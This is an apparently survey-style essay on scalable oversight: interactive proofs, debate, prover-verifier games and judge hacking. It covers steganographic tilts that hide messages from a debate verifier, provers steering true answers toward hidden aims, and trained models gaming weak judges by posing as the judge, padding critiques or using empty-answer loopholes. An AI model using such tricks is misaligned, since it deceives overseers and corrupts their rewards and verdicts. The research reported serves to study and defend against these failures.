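Suppose B = 100, E = 0.2, e = 0.9 and α = 0.5. She always has formal authority, but she has real authority only the 20 percent of the time that she makes the choice herself. He effectively makes it 72 percent of the time, and nothing happens in the remaining 8 percent. Her expected profit is 56. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss loses more control when she has many subordinates to supervise or has to decide quickly, and people who oversee AI systems are often in both situations.

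Whether soundness changes this depends on what the subordinate has to prove. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. An interactive proof can turn soft information into hard information by letting the boss verify statements she couldn't have checked on her own. In the basic model, this doesn't give her any more control. She learns exactly how much the subordinate's project would earn her and still approves it, because she doesn't know about the better project he left out.

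In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which hard information does help. Three projects are worth considering, but one of them would lose the boss money. She can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows that his proposal isn't the losing one. Her veto makes him reveal information, but he still chooses between the other two.

With interactive proofs, she could set a stricter condition and approve a project only if he proves that no other project would earn her more. This is a "for every" claim, which a suitable protocol may let her check. She would then get her favorite project whenever either of them is informed, and her expected profit would rise from 56 to 92. She would have real authority without having to learn what the other projects are worth.

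However, the subordinate does his research partly because he hopes to get his own favorite. Suppose her favorite is worth half as much to him, on average, as his own, and each extra bit of effort gets harder in proportion to the effort he has already put in. If he has to propose her favorite and she does as much research as before, he halves his effort. Then e drops to 0.45 and her expected profit falls back to 56, so she has gained control but no profit. This may matter less for AI systems, since developers can use training to influence how hard the systems work.

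The boss also has to be willing to carry out her threat to veto. If the subordinate will prove only that his project would make some money, a boss who wants a profit will be tempted to accept. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient boss with many subordinates can build a reputation for how she uses her veto. A verifier with a fixed procedure doesn't need a reputation, because it rejects anything less than the required proof. The people who run it can still lower the requirement, and they are most likely to do so when they urgently need an answer.

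If the system acts first and people can intervene only afterward, they lose some control even with a perfect verifier. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The subordinate starts a project without asking, and the boss can stop it only at a cost. If stopping it costs 30, the boss will accept a project that earns her 20 less than another would. People who rely on Alice's answer unless Bob objects, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose for systems in use, may be in the boss's position if they later disagree with the result.

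It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a verifier has real authority. Aghion and Tirole point out that counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates can be misleading, because they may not propose what they expect her to reject. Similarly, a verifier that has accepted every claim for a year might accept anything, or it might have deterred every false claim. An auditor could find out by submitting some false claims, but this would test only whether the verdicts are correct. To learn whether they are the verifier's own, the auditor would have to ask who chose the claims and what happened after a rejection.

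If the guarantee is perfect, the verifier can keep full authority over the standard, provided it wrote the program or could have changed it. The authority to decide what happens has to come from outside the protocol, from people willing and able to act on a rejection. Soundness adds most to the authority to choose the question, because the verifier can require a proof of exactly the claim it chooses, even from a far more capable prover. In the contract example, the developer chooses the question. The lawyer has no say in it, although her judgments define the right answer.

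## What can a prover still steer without getting a falsehood accepted?

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a supply contract, and the system can write 50 drafts in which the lawyer would approve every passage. Some renew each year unless the client cancels in time, and some send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of the local court. The system submits a draft that renews automatically and names an arbitration firm in which the system's maker owns shares. It proves that the lawyer would approve every passage, and the protocol accepts. Soundness doesn't prevent this choice, because the claim is true.

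One such choice may not matter much, but if the system writes a thousand contracts and names the same arbitration firm in all of them, it has sent that firm a thousand clients without getting a falsehood accepted. A prover can also choose which true claims to put forward, and its arguments can leave the verifier with beliefs about things the prover wasn't asked to prove.

### Requiring one particular answer

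Complexity theorists call a task that may have several valid answers a search problem. In an ordinary proof for a search problem, the prover can submit any valid answer. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, added the requirement that each input x has one official answer, s(x), and that the verifier ends up with that one or none:

- Some prover gets the verifier to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
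- Whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs s(x) or rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The main example is finding a renaming of vertices that turns one graph into another. Two triangles have six such renamings, and a prover could ordinarily send any of them. In the new protocol, the official renaming is the one that comes first in dictionary order. The prover shows that no earlier one works by proving that specially constructed pairs of graphs are not isomorphic.

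This is unlikely to work in a fixed number of rounds for the hardest problems in NP, because it would contradict a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. With more rounds, the prover can use sum-check to show that its answer comes first, but it may need enormous computing power. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols for some easier problems, where the prover's computation is feasible and the verifier does much less work than solving the problem would take.

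Sum-check doesn't work for contracts that a lawyer has to judge. Debate could in principle handle the claim "no acceptable draft comes earlier in the alphabet", since Bob can refute it by producing an earlier acceptable draft. Requiring the alphabetically first acceptable draft would take the choice away from the prover, but that draft might be a poor contract for the client, and no real system could find it.

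### A message inside the margin of error

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater with two objectives. Its task objective is what the protocol rewards, here winning the debate. Its latent objective is some other effect it wants its messages to have. The debater looks for a strategy that serves the latent objective while keeping its chance of winning above an acceptable level.

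In one example, Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. She also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so she picks evidence of danger that also suggests neglect. The judge rules correctly on the bridge but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, a question nobody has examined.

Holland and colleagues measure how much information about a hidden yes-or-no fact someone could extract from what the verifier sees. They don't test whether people would be fooled. Even correct answers can carry such information. Suppose a long list contains 400 marked entries, and the task is to find any one of them. Either 300 are in the first half and 100 in the second, or the other way round. A program that looks at random entries until it finds a marked one is always right, and on average it takes equally long in both cases. But three times out of four, its answer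 comes from the half with more marked entries. After nine independent searches, someone who guesses that this is the half most of the answers came from will be right about 95 percent of the time. A program can also send a message that has nothing to do with the list, by searching the first half more often when the message is "yes".

The main analysis uses the doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states, at each step, the probability that a human would say yes. She can add a small amount Δ to every probability if the hidden fact is true and subtract it if not. If people would say yes half the time and Δ is 0.0004, she reports 0.5004 or 0.4996.

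Bob can't do much about this, because the protocol has to tolerate small errors in Alice's figures. With K = 1, the lowest sensitivity the theorem covers, the verifier sides with Bob only if Alice's figure differs from the sampled opinions by at least 1/600. If he objects to a difference of 0.0004, he will almost certainly lose. But the tilt barely affects the verdict. As long as Δ is below 1/2,400, Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation says yes.

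Over many rounds, the tilt becomes detectable. If yes and no are equally likely at every step, an honest record of 6.25 million rounds contains about 3,125,000 yeses, typically give or take 1,250. Alice's tilt adds or removes 2,500, so a reader who knows what to look for can tell which she did about 98 percent of the time. Holland and colleagues prove that the disclosure grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until a fixed share of the secret has leaked. If Alice halves the tilt, she needs four times as many rounds to disclose the same amount.

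This is a slow way to send a message. After 1,000 rounds, the same reader would be right only 51 percent of the time. The message can get through much faster if Bob objects, because the verifier then sees Alice's actual figure. Suppose she bases her estimates on 1,000 samples, so an honest figure has at most three decimal places. A report of 0.5004 has four, so it reveals the secret at once.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's last W reports together. The verifier samples human opinions for all of them and adds up her errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, so random errors mostly cancel while a steady tilt accumulates. With K = 1, an Alice whose tilt is at least 1/(150·√W) wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least three in five.

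To catch a tilt of 0.0004, Bob needs a window of about 280 rounds, and the verifier then has to collect roughly 600 times as many opinions as for a dispute over one step. Alice can respond with a smaller tilt and a longer debate. She could also signal "yes" by tilting upward on odd rounds and downward on even ones, and "no" by doing the reverse, so that her errors cancel within the window. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the steady tilt, not to keep hidden messages out of the record. The check also doesn't limit which evidence on the bridge Alice chooses to cite, since each item may be accurate.

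### Making the choice random

If a verifier can't tell which acceptable answers serve a hidden purpose, it can try to stop the prover from favoring any of them. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, proposes a way to do this for open-ended tasks such as coding and research advice. The team assumes no single failure would be catastrophic, but that a system could misuse many correct answers over time. For example, it could write working code that leaves openings for later attacks.

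Rewarding the system for variety during training might not remove a security hole. The team expects that finding the most varied policy is usually infeasible, and a system that falls short of it could add variety by renaming variables while leaving the same hole in every version. They suggest a game instead, which would work like this for contracts.

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some contracts "evil". The rule need not have anything to do with real harm.
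2. Alice submits a contract without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule doesn't flag her contract, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can write a contract that scores about as well and that the rule doesn't flag. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice always submits the same one of 50 equally good drafts, Bob can flag that draft and win every time. The best strategy for each of them is to pick a draft uniformly at random, in which case Bob wins one game in 50 on average.

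The team starts with the modest goal of making at least half of Alice's outputs harmless. They assume that near every harmful output there is a harmless one with a similar score, such as the same code without the flaw. This isn't quite enough, because many harmful outputs could share one harmless neighbor. Suppose a good contract has 49 variants, each with a different harmful clause. The good contract is the harmless neighbor of all 49, so a random choice among the 50 is harmful 98 percent of the time. To get to half, each harmful output needs a harmless neighbor of its own. The team does say that "near" would need a formal definition.

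Real systems can't search through every possible rule, so the team suggests that Bob write his rule as a short prompt. An output counts as evil if a language model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. This test ignores arbitrary changes to variable names, because no short prompt could describe them. The test works only if short prompts can describe the harms that matter. Bob and Alice might also share a harmful goal and cooperate to protect it.

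In the discussion of the post, one reader objected that Bob could reverse any useful rule and flag all the harmless contracts instead. An Alice who always behaves well would then lose, so the game would push her toward doing harm about half the time. The reader saw no way to reduce that to nearly zero. A defender of the proposal replied that harmless outputs usually far outnumber harmful ones, so always behaving well is already close to choosing at random. But the defender doubted that the game could bring the total probability of harm close to zero for something like hidden backdoors in code.

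The defender thought it more realistic to stop harmful choices from serving the same purpose. If a plan needs ten answers to come out a certain way, and each independently does so half the time, the plan works about once in 1,000 attempts. This approach would deal with the arbitrator who appears in every contract, but it wouldn't help if one clause could ruin the client.

The reader preferred to penalize a system for departing from what a capable, careful person would do next. The defender worried that this would limit the system to human ability and require a continuing supply of human examples. An experiment the defender suggested could help settle the disagreement. It would train a model to write vulnerable code, then have it play the game to see whether the rate of vulnerabilities returns to normal.

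### Persuading a judge without lying

Economists have studied how far one party can influence another with truthful information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

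With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30 percent who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from a less accurate investigation, one that returns a guilty result for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation produces a "guilty" report for all 30 guilty defendants and for 3/7 × 70 = 30 innocent ones. When the judge sees this report, the probability of guilt is 30/60, or one half. She is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she then does what the prosecutor wants. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, including 30 innocent people, although she reasons perfectly and nobody has lied to her.

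Rational updating allows this because it only requires her beliefs to average out to the original 30 percent. They do, since she thinks guilt is 50 percent likely in 60 cases and impossible in the other 40. The prosecutor makes the report just convincing enough for a conviction so that it applies to as many defendants as possible.

A soundness bound, by contrast, applies to each false claim separately. If the claim is "this defendant is guilty", the prosecutor's investigation leads the judge to accept it for an innocent defendant with probability 3/7, or about 43 percent, which exceeds even the loosest standard bound of 1/3. The table compares the average results for 100 defendants, assuming the sound tests never miss a guilty one.

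| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Test with soundness error 1/3 | 30 | at most about 23 | at least about 77 |
| Test with soundness error 1/100 | 30 | fewer than 1 | more than 99 |
| Fully accurate | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The judge is right in 70 cases with or without the prosecutor's investigation, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of his information. In an interactive proof, the verifier's side sets the error rate, and the prover can't raise it.

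A judge could get a similar result without an interactive proof if she could commit to convicting only when guilt is at least 99 percent likely. The prosecutor would then have to cut his false positives to about 0.4 percent of innocent defendants, and she would convict about 30.3 percent of all defendants. Without such a commitment, he knows she will convict whenever guilt is at least 50 percent likely.

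Soundness protects her only if it covers the question she cares about. An AI system could prove, with an error probability of one in a million, that it carried out the prosecutor's investigation correctly and that the result was "guilty". The claim would be true in all 60 cases, even though half of those defendants would be innocent. For most important questions about the world, including guilt, no one has a protocol that proves the fact itself rather than a report about the evidence.

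### What competing parties bring out

Courts don't rely on the prosecutor alone, and debate is also meant to give the other side a voice. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition between parties brings out all the relevant facts, assuming the parties can give a decision maker verifiable information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is shrewd and already knows what the relevant facts could be and what each party wants. For example, a used-car buyer who knows that every dealer has an inspection report can treat a missing report as bad news.

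If the decision maker is less shrewd or less informed, competition between the parties is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare, competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and skepticism. This matters for debate because the judge is supposed to know less than the debaters, and the zero-sum rule gives the debaters opposite interests in the verdict.

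Skepticism about missing evidence wouldn't help Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, because the prosecutor discloses everything he has found and has simply avoided finding out more. A defense lawyer could order a further test, but that wouldn't necessarily lead the judge to the truth. Of the 60 people the prosecutor's investigation marked "guilty", 30 are guilty, and the defense could order a test that identifies just one of them. The probability of guilt among the other 59 then falls to 29/59, slightly below one half, so the judge acquits them all.

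A prosecutor who expects this will choose an investigation that settles every case, because the defense can exploit any doubt he leaves. The judge then convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else. She learns the truth in every case because the two sides want opposite verdicts and either can afford to investigate whatever the other leaves uncertain. If the defense can't afford a test, she convicts 60, as before.

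The makers of AI systems aren't exact opponents like these two lawyers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models several AI providers that each commit to a strategy for conversing with a user, who knows their strategies and responds in her own interest. In equilibrium, she can do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider, provided certain conditions hold. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes the main one as the user's goals being close to some weighted average of the providers' goals.

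Suppose a client cares equally about a low price and an easy exit from the contract. One provider's system favors low prices and another's favors easy exits, so an equal mix of the two matches her goals. If both systems also favor automatic renewal, which she dislikes, every mix contains that preference and the guarantee no longer applies. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this approach to many users and finds that providers competing for each user separately have to reveal full information to win them over. These results describe equilibria in economic models, so they depend on users responding well to what each provider does.

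### Choices that nobody disputes

Competition between provers is most effective when a prover withholds a fact that would change the verdict. A reader of *Unexploitable search* made this point about one of its examples, a research adviser that keeps quiet about a flaw in an experiment. Advice that mentions the flaw is better, so a critic trying to win has a reason to bring it up. This works if a person can recognize the flaw once somebody points it out.

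Alice and Bob are rewarded for opposite verdicts, which gives Bob no reason to object to a choice that doesn't affect the verdict. In a debate about whether the lawyer would approve every passage, he can't win by pointing out that the contract renews automatically, because the lawyer would approve that clause. If Bob is a copy of Alice, he may share her preference for it.

The developer can open more of these choices to dispute by asking a stricter question, as the boss does when she demands proof that no other project would earn her more. If Alice has to defend the claim that the lawyer would like her draft at least as much as any other Bob can produce, Bob can submit the same contract without automatic renewal and win if the lawyer prefers it. In the bridge example, the judge can ask separately what caused the damage, which gives Bob a reason to present evidence against neglected maintenance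 as the cause. Competition can remove most of Alice's freedom over things the verifier would care about if she saw the alternatives, provided Bob can find them.

A prover can still steer choices the lawyer is indifferent to. She may know nothing about either of two arbitrators, and she can't see a pattern across a thousand contracts by reading one. For choices like these, the developer could let both debaters add names to a list of acceptable arbitrators and then draw one at random for each contract.

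## Does the guarantee survive when provers and verifiers are trained?

In the protocols so far, the verifier follows a written procedure and, at most, asks a person some questions. Consulting a person is hard when training an AI system. A developer who wants a model to write good contracts may have to score millions of drafts, too many for the lawyer to check even one passage of each. Developers usually have a second AI model judge the drafts, and they reward the first model when the judge approves.

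Nobody has proved that a trained judge is sound. The judge learns its standard from examples, and the model in training, called the policy, earns reward whenever it exploits an error in that standard. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins approval this way instead of by being right.

### Two networks invent a proof system

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies whether two neural networks can learn a sound protocol by playing against each other. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. In one task, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to answer yes only if it found a plus there. When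 the image had none, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier answered no.

Anil and colleagues state their goal in terms of recall, the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and precision, the share of accepted claims that are true:

- Possibility of perfect recall: some prover can get the verifier to accept every true claim.
- Guarantee of perfect precision: no prover can get it to accept a false one.

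These correspond to completeness and soundness. Training only pushes each network toward whatever works against the other, so it doesn't aim at either property directly. If all goes well, they reach an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its strategy. Whether an equilibrium is sound depends on which network commits to a strategy first.

Suppose half of all claims are true and the prover commits first. Its penalty on each claim is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier learns to give false claims a p near 0, which makes the penalty on those claims very large. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier can do no better than p = 1/2 on every claim, and the prover's penalty is only log 2, about 0.69, each time. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing.

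If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, a sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover, because neither can start a protocol alone. If the verifier sees the claim before choosing its rule, it can choose the right answer to that claim without learning how to check claims.

The verifier has to commit to a rule first, before it sees the claim. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game is then complete and sound, provided the verifier could adopt a complete and sound rule. A verifier with a flawed rule could always do better by switching to that one, since the prover would respond by sending valid proofs. Commitment helps the verifier for the same reason it helped the judge who could announce her standard of proof before the prosecutor chose his investigation.

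Real training adjusts both networks in small steps and may never reach such an equilibrium. To see how close training had come, Anil and colleagues froze a trained verifier and optimized messages directly to fool it. The protocol still worked on two algorithmic tasks, but verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. This is good evidence that training against an adversary makes a verifier more robust, but it covers only the attacks the researchers tried.

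### Solutions that people can check

In 2024 Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI played the game with language models from the GPT-4 family. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, uses a narrower form of soundness, in which the verifier has to resist only provers from the same model family as the honest one. They prove that a prover and verifier are complete and sound exactly when they form an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. The theorem assumes that the family contains every fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, but language models are random and can express only some of these rules. The result identifies the equilibrium as the goal of training but doesn't show that training will reach it, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of finding it efficiently.

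The experiment used grade-school math problems with known answers, and each round had two stages.

1. The researchers trained a small verifier to recognize correct solutions, using a mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained a larger prover to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

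The verifier became harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues also gave solutions to people with limited time, who found those from a model trained only to be correct hard to evaluate. Training in the game kept solutions legible but sacrificed some accuracy, a loss they call a legibility tax.

Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues found it surprising and encouraging that solutions legible to a small model are also legible to people. The decline in accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions matters more for soundness, because the training that made the verifier more robust also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving the people the verifier was supposed to stand in for. A developer can release only the helpful prover, but then the protection comes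 from knowing which prover is which.

The method also needs known correct answers to reward either role. It can teach a model to explain answers the developer already has, but Kirchner and colleagues leave tasks without such answers to future work.

### Learning the questions, or fixing them

In both games the prover sends a single message, so in theory the verifier can check only claims with short certificates, the class NP. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier ask follow-up questions, which in theory extends what it can check to PSPACE, or to NEXP with two provers. The paper also proves that equilibria of the single-message game can fail to correspond to sound protocols once the players may use a wider range of strategies.

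Hammond and Adam-Day's verifier has to learn what to ask from labeled examples, and it matters how we score its mistakes. Suppose it checks 1,000 programs written by a stronger model and is wrong only about 10 faulty ones, which fool it every time. Its average error is 1 percent, but its worst-case error is 100 percent, because a prover that submits one of those 10 always succeeds. Interactive proofs bound the worst-case error, while machine learning usually minimizes the average. Hammond and Adam-Day would prefer to minimize the worst case for safety-critical systems, but a dataset includes only the worst case among its own examples, and a prover can submit a program that isn't in it.

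A developer can avoid this problem by training only the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a model self-proving if it answers questions and then proves its answers to a hand-written verifier that has been proved sound. Training can use records of successful proofs or reward the model whenever the verifier accepts.

For example, a model might output 6 as the greatest common divisor of 42 and 30. It can prove this by showing that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 3·30 − 2·42. Any number that divides both 42 and 30 also divides 3·30 − 2·42, so no common divisor exceeds 6. The verifier needs only a few multiplications to check the proof, and a wrong answer can't pass. Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct.

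Here the guarantee survives training, since soundness covers every prover, including any that training produces. Bad training only makes the model less useful. If the model convinces the verifier on 95 percent of questions, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 1 percent, the model is right on at least 94 percent. A sound verifier also checks the particular answer a user cares about, and would probably reject it if it were wrong. An average score, such as 90 percent on algebra tests, doesn't show whether that answer is correct.

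This works only where someone can write the verifier, which nobody can do for the lawyer's contract.

### Debate against a weaker judge

For tasks that depend on judgment, developers must rely on a judge that can make mistakes, and they hope that in a debate an opponent will point them out. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. The debates were about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages the debaters chose to quote, so the debaters' advantage came partly from having more information.

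In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate with a judge that sees the whole problem but is less capable than the debaters. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training with rewards from an AI judge.) They trained a model of roughly the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition math. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about two-thirds of the problems itself. They kept the judge frozen and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

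1. Alice writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, who is the same model with a different prompt, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remainder.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without Bob. The judge's approval kept rising, while Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to insert comments posing as the judge or Bob. Nearly a third of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

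With Bob taking part, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks were similar, at 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the true answers. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without debate and training on the true answers. These figures pool four runs with debate and three without it, but there was only one run with the true answers, and Kenton and colleagues say that their statistics overstate the certainty. The stability is more valuable than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

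Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. When Alice argued alone, she quickly fooled this judge. A critique from Bob helped, and letting Alice reply helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge. The debates themselves were less impressive, with Bob making up quotations from Alice's solution and Alice answering in capital letters.

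### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob's critiques stayed short because Kenton and colleagues penalized him for going over a limit of 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge, which favored length, sided with him on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a blog post with the same title as the paper that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The paper describes judge hacking as the probable result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

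It is odd for soundness to depend on a word limit. Kenton and colleagues point out that the limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. They could tell that they needed the limit because they had the correct answers. A developer training a model to write contracts would not have correct answers to check against, and would see Bob win almost every debate without knowing whether he deserved to.

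Another of their experiments bears on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They kept Alice frozen and trained Bob with the true answers. He became good at saying whether her solution was right when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The theorems for debate require that the debater who is right be able to win, and Bob had trouble getting the judge to accept the truth even though he could learn to recognize it.

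Wells and colleagues also used debate to train a model on math with a weaker judge, and in 2026 they reported a less favorable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate but the judge became less reliable, because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their problems, so they weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. The Google DeepMind model was more capable, but its problems were harder, and it still had to learn to solve them and to criticize solutions.

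This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two experiments differ in several ways. The results are also more similar than they look. Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of hacking before they limited Bob's critiques, so the limit probably accounts for part of the difference. In both experiments, the solutions improved even though the critic behaved badly.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton allow Bob to lie as long as the pressure he applies improves Alice's first answer, because only that answer is used. They compare him to an attorney who argues a case as hard as possible whatever the facts. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but it gives up any assurance that the judge's verdict on a particular answer can be trusted. It also works only if both sides keep trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say models that already had their own goals could easily collude to fool the judge.

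They expect each generation of AI systems to supply the reward for training the next, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. The lawyer would then answer no questions during training. Her standard would affect training only to the extent that the judge had learned it, or that people caught the judge departing from it in an audit and acted on what they found.

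### When a weak judge listens to a critic

A critic can be right and still have no effect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without training any of them. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. The weaker model judged whether the answer was right, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree.

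The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, mainly by reducing how often the judge accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing false acceptances is more useful for training than reducing false rejections, because a false acceptance rewards the policy for flawed work.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken, tending to summarize the disagreement instead of settling it. A verifier in an interactive proof can't skip checks like this, because its procedure specifies them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before using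 debate, though they treat the pattern as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs. A later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that the same three pairs also improve on math, and that debate helps once the judge is capable enough.

### What an error rate measures

Even without a proof, a developer can measure how often a judge accepts wrong answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this before and during training. The policies were small models solving grade-school math, and the judge saw each solution but not the right answer. The table shows results for the smallest policy, which has half a billion parameters, against three judges from the same model family.

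| Judge's size | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy before training | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 44.9% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 26.5% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16.1% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

Each row gives two error rates for the same judge, which did not change during training. Both rates are correct for the answers Wang measured them on. The policy had moved toward the kind of wrong answer that its judge accepts. Many of these answers are fluent solutions with one mistake. For example, the largest judge accepted a solution from a slightly larger policy in which every step is right until the last, which adds 5 + 8 + 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

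Wang found that the depth of hacking varied with the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest instead that hacking gets worse as the policy becomes more capable relative to the judge. But in two comparisons chosen in advance, Wang's policy fooled its judge sooner when the judge had the larger lead. The study had only 12 combinations of policy and judge, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the policy. It can't formally separate the two explanations, and it provides little evidence about a judge far weaker than the model it oversees.

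The judge with the lower overall error rate can even be the worse choice for training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare an answer with the correct one and still accept some empty answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces it by chance and the judge then rewards it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the rate at which the policy produces the trick by the rate at which the judge accepts it, and call the result exposure. If the policy writes 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2 percent of them and works 60 percent of the time earns about three rewards per step. A second trick that appears in 0.5 percent and works 90 percent of the time earns about one. The policy will probably learn the first trick sooner, although the judge is worse at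 catching the second.

In all 12 main runs where the policy began to exploit the judge, it started with the trick that had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate on each trick alone predicted the first trick in only six of those runs. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9 percent was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a judge with 93.3 percent was exploited in only one of three. The policy exploited its judge only on hard problems, which are also the ones people most want help with. On these problems, right answers are rare and a successful trick is often the only thing that earns a reward.

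Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the policy beforehand, because a small model rarely produces them on its own. Exposure predicts only which trick comes first, and in several runs a second trick with a higher acceptance rate later replaced it.

Hacking doesn't require training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found the same effect on code and competition math when a judge picked the best of several answers from an unchanged model. If a judge has an independent 1 percent chance of accepting each wrong answer, someone who submits 100 wrong answers has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

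A verifier in an interactive proof can offset a prover's extra attempts by running more rounds, because its errors come from its own random coin flips. A learned judge's errors come mostly from the answer it is judging, so it tends to repeat a mistake when asked again. Kenton and colleagues took eight votes on every solution, but Alice still fooled the judge when she had no opponent.

A measured error rate is a fair substitute for a proof if the prover is no longer being trained, nobody picks its answers by whether the verifier accepts them, and the questions in use resemble those in the test. If the verifier rejects all of 3,000 wrong answers drawn at random from the trained prover, one can be 95 percent confident that it accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 of that prover's wrong answers on such questions. The measurement gives no bound for a different prover, or for the same one after more training.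 Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something counteracts it. A verifier that has been proved sound, like the one for greatest common divisors, is an exception, but only for the exact claim it checks.

Even a limited measurement requires knowing which answers are wrong. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge to decide which answers are correct. The error rate would then count cases where the two judges disagree, and would miss every wrong answer that both accept.

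## Do human judges behave as the theorems require?

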